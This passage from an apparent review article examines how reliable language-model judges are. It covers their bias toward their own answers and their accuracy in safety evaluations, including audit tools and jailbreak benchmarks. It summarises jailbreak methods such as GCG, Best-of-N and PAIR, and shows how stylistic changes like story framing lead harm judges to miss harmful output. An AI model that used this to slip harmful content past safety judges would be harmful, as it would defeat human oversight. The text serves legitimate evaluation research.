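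Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. The better answer stays the same, and so does the judge. They then calculate

self-preference = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer.

On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 34%. Its self-preference is the difference, about 20 points, so the 54% alone would overstate the bias. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33% chance, and the same subtraction leaves −5 points, so it slightly favoured other models' wrong answers over its own.

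Across the reproduced experiments, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured bias, leaving 10.4%. These figures come from the paper's results table and conclusion, though its abstract can be read as saying that 89.6% of the bias remained. The average covers 50 combinations of judge and dataset and excludes four from the summary experiments.

The remaining bias varies more than the average suggests. A statistically significant preference remained in 28 of the 54 combinations. In most of the others the result was zero or negative, and negative results raise the average because they count as reductions of more than 100%. For Qwen2.5 72B, 31% to 40% of the measured bias remained on each of three datasets. On the summaries, the effect reversed and the GPT models favoured other models' losing summaries over their own. This may be partly because losing summaries can differ in quality,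 and some of the substitutes came from newer models than GPT-4.

#### Objective criteria

One might expect self-preference to disappear when the judge only has to check facts. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can verify, such as whether an answer contains commas or whether code passes a given test. Twelve models wrote the outputs and also judged them, one criterion at a time. For each judge, the researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed, and calculated

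self-preference ratio = rate of wrongly passing its own failures / rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failures.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives the ratios for the largest models tested from each developer and for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The medical column compares the judge with a majority vote of five judges, since no program can check the medical criteria.

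| Judge | Code tests | Following instructions | Medical chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

As a judge, GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to wrongly pass a failed test when the code was its own than when it came from an unrelated model, yet 97% of its verdicts on code were correct. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 tests for each of 12 models, including itself. Its own code fails 50 tests, and the judge wrongly passes 20 of them, or 40%. Code from the ten unrelated models fails 4,000 tests, and the judge wrongly passes 80, or 2%. The first rate is 20 times the second, but the 20 mistakes on its own code are less than 0.2% of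 all 12,000 verdicts. Overall accuracy can therefore be high despite this bias, just as overall agreement can be high when sensitivity is low.

Part of the ratio probably reflects difficulty, since GPT-5 writes good code and its remaining errors may be harder to spot than a weaker model's. When Pombal and colleagues grouped solutions by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was around 14 among the harder ones, about 7 among easier ones and zero in the easiest group. A model that misunderstands a problem while writing code may also make the same mistake while judging, which would inflate its score without any favouritism.

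Self-preference was far from universal. On instruction following, the ratio was clearly above 1 for only two of the twelve judges, and GPT-5's ratio was too uncertain to tell (95% interval 0.48 to 2.53). In medical chat, both Llama judges were harsher on their own failures than on other models'. Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked criteria. Letting GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer did not reduce self-preference.

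#### Hiding who wrote the answer

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues suggests that hiding the author's name does little to prevent self-preference. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model doesn't appear to favour itself just because it writes well.

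All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 200 of the questions, showing the name of each answer's author slightly reduced the average gap, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the grading criteria also made little difference.

Uncertainty could explain part of this result, but not all of it. An unsure judge ranks answers closer to the middle, which would raise the two weak Qwen models' rankings of their own answers. It would lower Claude Opus 5's rankings of its own answers, which ranked first overall, yet Opus still put them about one place higher than the other judges did. A bigger weakness is that the study compares judges only with one another. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so in some cases the model that wrote an answer may have been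 right about it and the other judges wrong.

If the names do not matter, the judges are probably responding to something in the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on work that contained no model-written text. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then judged the choices. Once the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the judges no longer favoured their own choices overall.

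Labels did affect scores in this experiment. Judges gave a selection about 4.9 out of 7 on average when the prompt called it "your own", and 4.5 when the prompt credited it to "another language model". Who had actually made the selection had almost no effect. The medical study seems to conflict with this result, possibly because its labels were model names and a model may not know its own name. Researchers should still leave out authorship labels because they can bias a judge, although removing them may not make the judge impartial.

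Familiar wording is a likely cause of the remaining bias. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave models from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did, even though no judge graded its own answers. Text from the same family was about twice as predictable to the judge per word fragment. Accounting for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%, though this does not prove that familiarity caused it. Pombal and colleagues found that on code, self-preference persisted even among the most predictable outputs. It was concentrated in outputs that the judge recognised as its own, which fits the earlier result on summaries.

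### Panels of judges

A panel takes a majority vote among judges from different families, so a judge biased towards its own outputs has only one vote. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges, including GPT-5, and measured how often the panel wrongly passed code tests that GPT-5 had failed. The ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5 and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On instruction following, where the bias was already small, the panel made no statistically clear difference.

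Panels do not remove the bias completely because their members make some of the same mistakes, and a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most members share. On code tests that all twelve models had failed, "fail" was the only correct verdict. The judges' verdicts still agreed more than chance would predict because the judges wrongly passed some of the same failures.

A panel's verdicts also depend on which judges are in it. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the reference panel had one judge from each of four model families. Switching to a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two models being compared changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons. Some of those changes may come from the judges' strong position bias rather than favouritism towards their own family. The researchers recommend that no family under comparison dominate the panel, and that reports show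 how the results change with its membership.

### Why high agreement does not protect a ranking

When researchers compare two models, a judge's random errors tend to cancel out because each model gains from some and loses from others, but biased errors shift the result toward one model. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of answers from models A and B, and prefer each model's answer in 500. A judge disagrees with them on 100 pairs. If 50 of its errors favour each model, the result is still a draw. If 80 favour A and 20 favour B, model A wins by 560 to 440. The judge agrees with people on 90% of pairs in both cases.

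Models at the top of a ranking are often close enough for a judge's bias toward its own answers to matter. On a medical benchmark scored out of 100, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points more than the reference panel did, after allowing for how lenient it was in general. Neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a chatbot leaderboard, differed by a median of only 1.09 percentage points when Awuni and colleagues checked. Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 agreed with people least when the models being compared were close in performance.

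Raising a judge's agreement with people does not necessarily reduce its bias. Soumik gave Claude Sonnet 4 a prompt that combined a grading rubric with step-by-step reasoning, and ran each comparison in both orders. The model's agreement with people rose from 58% to 69.5%, but its style bias also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73.

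## How judges have performed in safety experiments

In several recent safety studies, judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Judges have done much worse on the outputs of jailbreak attacks, with some scoring close to chance. Much of the gap comes from which outputs the researchers checked and what they asked the judge to decide.

### Checks that went well

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether models help with scientific misconduct, such as inventing results. Each of its 270 scenarios is written as four requests for misconduct, ranging from "Most Overt" to "Most Covert", and one legitimate request. Sixteen models produced 21,600 responses. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each response complied or refused, and three people labelled a sample of 1,000. Agreement with the majority human label, measured by kappa, was 0.857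 for GPT-5.5 and 0.868 for Claude Opus 4.7, while agreement between pairs of people ranged from 0.852 to 0.894.

The overall figure slightly overstates the judges' performance because it appears to count help with a legitimate request as a separate category, and the judges' prompts already told them which requests were legitimate. On the misconduct requests alone, the published agreement and refusal rates imply a kappa of about 0.77 for GPT-5.5.

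Agreement was lowest on the "Covert" requests, with kappas of 0.545 and 0.527. It was above 0.9 on the "Most Covert" requests, so subtlety alone can't explain the low agreement. The "Covert" requests ask for advice, such as how to write up an unfinished experiment without weakening the paper's story, and a response can mix honest and dishonest suggestions. The "Most Covert" requests ask for a specific piece of work, such as a results table with the missing row filled in, which a model either produces or doesn't. Kappa was also only about 0.6 on the "Most Overt" requests, which often ask whether something is acceptable.

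People also agreed with one another less on the "Covert" requests (0.657), but the two judges agreed with each other at 0.846. The judges seem to interpret these responses in a shared way that people don't, and adding the second judge would not have revealed this difference. However, the study's most striking result, that models failed to refuse 71.7% of "Most Covert" requests, comes from the version that the judges graded most accurately.

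Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five models harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles that contained the answers. One judge compared responses with a reference answer, which tests accuracy rather than harm. They report a kappa of 0.90 to 0.92 for this judge on 100 examples. Another judge sorted refusals by reason. Its kappa was 0.71 with one person and 0.73 with another, compared with 0.86 between the two people. In almost all the disagreements, the people thought the response was not a refusal, but the judge could not give that answer because its prompt offered only three reasons for refusing.

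Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured harm by a majority vote of three judges trained for safety work, and they report no human labels to check it against. Agreement between the judges was only 0.47 to 0.66, partly because they define harm differently. Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the responses about fraud, while the other two flagged about 15% and 16%, and none of ShieldGemma's four policies is about fraud. All three judges showed broadly the same trends across models and conditions, so those comparisons are more reliable than any single rate of harm.

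### Anthropic's audit tools

Some judges grade whole conversations. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, one model plays the user and simulates software tools to test another model. A judge then scores each transcript for behaviours such as deception and flattery. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The launch announcement doesn't report how often the judge agreed with people. It presents the scores largely as a way to find transcripts worth reading, and calls the first evaluation "very provisional". A fairly inaccurate judge can still be useful for this, since a person reads what it flags. But Anthropic also used average scores to rank Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly ahead of GPT-5, and a small bias in the judge could reverse that ranking.

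Bloom, a related Anthropic tool, measures how often a chosen behaviour occurs. Its judge scores transcripts from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more usually counts as an instance of the behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 judges with those scores. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The team had refined the judge's prompts by looking at these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations.

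The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, or three to four each, so the check provides little evidence about any one behaviour. Rank correlation also doesn't detect a constant error. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high could still have a nearly perfect correlation, while pushing many transcripts over the threshold of 7. Opus 4.1 agreed with people best at the top and bottom of the scale, which is somewhat reassuring.

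Gupta and colleagues also ran a test that needs no human labels. They gave models hidden instructions to show ten odd behaviours, and checked whether Bloom scored them higher than the same models without the instructions. It did for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. So Bloom can detect deliberately added behaviour, though this is probably easier than detecting a faint natural tendency.

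### Judges on jailbreak outputs

The most worrying results come from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, who presented the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, and tried them on four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five attack methods:

- Direct prompting sends the plain request, here many times over.
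- GCG adds a string of characters, found by automated search, that makes the model more likely to start its answer by agreeing.
- GCG-REINFORCE runs a similar search but uses a judge's verdicts to guide it.
- Best-of-N sends many copies of the request with random changes to the characters.
- PAIR has a second model rewrite the request after each failure.

People labelled 6,642 of the outputs. Schwinn and colleagues then used 2,746 of these, half harmful and half harmless, to test four judges trained to recognise harmful content. The judges averaged around 55%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

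Schwinn and colleagues blame distribution shift, meaning that the outputs in an experiment differ from those the developers used to check the judge. They describe three sources of this shift. Attacks can produce garbled or unusual text. Each model under test has its own writing style, so a judge checked on one model may do badly on another. Some topics are also harder to grade than others; subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to grade than explicit violence.

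These shifts also interact, so researchers can't work out one error rate for an attack and apply it to every model. With direct prompting, for example, HarmBench's own judge was right on 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. Averaging the judges' scores did not help much, because the judges tended to fail on the same outputs. When the other three judges were all wrong, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time.

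### Why many attempts produce false successes

An attack success rate usually counts a request as broken if the judge flags any of the outputs it produced. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and each one gave the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the model never produces a harmful answer and the judge's errors are independent, then over n attempts

chance of a false success = 1 − specificityⁿ.

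If errors are independent, a judge with a specificity of 0.99 has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 failed attempts. With a specificity of 0.999 and 10,000 failed attempts, a false success is almost certain. In practice, errors on the same request are partly correlated, which lowers both probabilities, but attacks that make more attempts still produce more false successes.

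GCG-REINFORCE's search rewards any text the judge flags as harmful, so it may find harmless text that the judge flags by mistake.

To correct for false alarms, Schwinn and colleagues multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision. Suppose one attack has a reported success rate of 90% and the judge's precision on it is 0.2, while another has a rate of 50% and a precision of 0.6. The corrected rates are 18% and 30%, so the ranking reverses. In their paper's opening example, Best-of-N had the highest reported rate and the lowest corrected one.

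This correction is rough, because precision is measured per output and the success rate per request. If the judge flags ten outputs for one request and each has an independent 20% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 89%. Multiplying the success rate by 0.2 would then greatly understate the attack's success. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. But on some requests the model may never give a harmful answer, and then every flag is false however many there are, so someone still has to read a few of the flagged outputs.

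*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also found that changing the grading method can move the same family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. Repeating the plain requests appeared to work for 100% of them when a program checked only for refusal phrases, compared with 50% according to a judge and 42% according to an informal human reading. The judge's figure was slightly high, but far closer to the human figure than the phrase-matching result was.

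### What the coin-flip result covers

Schwinn and colleagues write that judges perform "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in tests of this kind. That is true of the outputs they tested, which were unusually hard to judge. People labelled only outputs that a trained version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This filter removed most of the plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. Labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget and taught the researchers little.

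Suppose an experiment produces 10,000 outputs, of which 9,000 are obvious refusals and 1,000 are hard cases. A judge that grades all the refusals and 55% of the hard cases correctly has an overall accuracy of 95.5%. It would look excellent in an ordinary check, but close to useless in a check of only the hard cases. The 55% matters more for measuring an attack success rate, because the result depends on how the hard cases are graded.

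Of the 6,642 outputs the first judge flagged, people rated 1,437 (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. (The paper's text swaps these percentages.) This is strong evidence that false alarms can make attack success rates much too high, although the sample includes attacks that produce many false alarms.

The study can't show how often judges miss harm, because no person saw the harmful outputs that the first judge wrongly judged harmless. If that judge tends to miss an attack's successes, the attack would look weak both before and after the correction.

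The human labels measure only whether the model was willing to comply, so raters could mark a response as harmful even if its code would not run or its instructions would fail. A judge that looks for useful content would disagree with some of these labels even if it read every response correctly. However, this does not explain most of the false alarms, since a response that barely tries to comply is unlikely to be useful.

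### Missed harm

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured both false alarms and missed harm. Four judges graded the same 596 answers, each labelled by three people. One was HarmBench's trained judge, and the other three were small open-weight chat models given a short grading prompt. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Share of answers flagged |
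|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

People rated about 45% of the answers harmful, but a researcher could have reported anything from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Multiplying the lowest estimate by precision would reduce it from 3% to 2.7%, slightly further from the human figure. A judge that misses this many harmful answers needs a correction that also uses sensitivity, as the 1978 formula does.

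The chat models had at most 7 billion parameters and had to answer in one word, and Gao did not tune their prompt. Their low sensitivities are therefore weak evidence about how GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 would perform. They do show that a judge can have high precision and still miss many positive cases, so high precision alone is not enough reason to trust a judge.

Gao recommends trained judges over prompted chat models, but the evidence is mixed. HarmBench's judge was 90% accurate in Gao's test, compared with 45% and 58% in the two examples from Schwinn and colleagues. Gao's test probably favored the judge, because the answers came from the set that HarmBench's developers had used to validate it. On new kinds of output, a trained judge may have no advantage.

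### Tone and style

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gave 11 judges pairs of answers and asked which was safer. The two answers were identical except that one began with an apology for being unable to respond. The correct verdict was therefore a tie, but most judges preferred the apologetic version, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time.

The effect was much smaller in realistic comparisons. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to every answer from one of two different models, that model's win rate changed by at most 15 percentage points. That is still enough to decide many comparisons, and it means a model trained to apologise more could look safer without being safer. One judge, Command R, marked apologies down, and its larger version was almost unaffected. Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably better at ignoring the apology.

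In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues had a model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in other styles. A person who relabelled the new versions gave almost exactly the same verdicts as before. When the answers read like a story, HarmBench's judge missed 18 of the 50 harmful ones, up from 6 in the original versions. Meta's LlamaGuard missed no more in stories than before, and all four judges tested did slightly better when the answers used bullet points. Jailbreaks that ask for fiction also change the style of the answers, so some judges will undercount their successes.

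These changes were not meant to deceive, and people who set out to fool a judge can do so far more often.

### The dispute over what to trust

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* that a judge should be checked against human labels on every new task. They had 11 models label 20 datasets that people had already labelled. GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels (kappa) ranged from 0.84, on choosing which answer better follows an instruction, to −0.24, on one set of safety ratings. As in Omar and colleagues' tests, success on one task was poor evidence of success on another.

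Safety and toxicity had some of the lowest scores, partly because models often declined to give a label and the researchers filled the gaps with random ones. Random labels pull kappa towards zero, not below it, so they don't explain the negative scores. Movva and colleagues found much better agreement between GPT-4 and human labels on what appear to be 350 of the same conversations, which suggests that the prompt and scoring method also matter a lot.

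Checking a judge once per task may not be enough, because its agreement with human labels can vary within a task. In SciIntBench, agreement depended on how the request was worded, and Schwinn and colleagues found that it depended on the pairing of attack and model. Their four models and five attacks make 20 pairings. Collecting 100 labels for each pairing would cost about $3,700 at the $1.84 per response that Souly and colleagues paid. Many research groups can afford that, but they would need new labels for every new attack or model.

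Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing only on requests whose outputs judges grade more accurately. They ranked their 100 requests by how accurately the four judges graded the outputs and kept the top 41 as a benchmark called ReliableBench, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. The case for this is that a comparison of two attacks doesn't need to cover every topic, and requests that mostly add noise make real differences harder to see.

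However, the requests that judges grade badly may include the subtle harms that most need testing, so a model could look safe because nobody tested it on them. An accuracy of 70% is also low when guessing gets 50%. The researchers used the same labels to choose the 41 requests and to measure the improvement, so part of the gain is probably luck and would shrink on new outputs. ReliableBench seems reasonable for comparing attacks, but not for deciding whether a model is safe.

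The human labels may also be wrong. If an expert makes a mistake in the official solution to a physics problem, a judge that accepts a model's correct answer will appear to have made an error. If experts can make such mistakes, hurried raters can surely mislabel a jailbreak. In one of Gao's checks, two people reviewed 80 harmful answers to which Gao had added harmless text. They disagreed on five, and in two of those a refusal at the start had misled one of them, just as it misleads judges. Bavaresco and colleagues add that a judge and a person may agree only because they share a bias.

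The physics example carries over only partly. Anyone with the training can check a calculation, but whether a response is harmful often depends on where a policy sets the threshold. Some safety questions, such as whether a piece of malicious code runs, can be tested directly, which is better than relying on a judge or a rater. For the rest, accepting the judge's verdict whenever it gives a good argument would be risky, since people tend to defer to confident suggestions. Researchers can instead ask new raters to relabel a mixture of disputed and undisputed outputs without showing them any earlier verdict. If the new raters agree with the judge on the disputed outputs and keep the original labels on the rest, the original labels on the disputed outputs were probably wrong.
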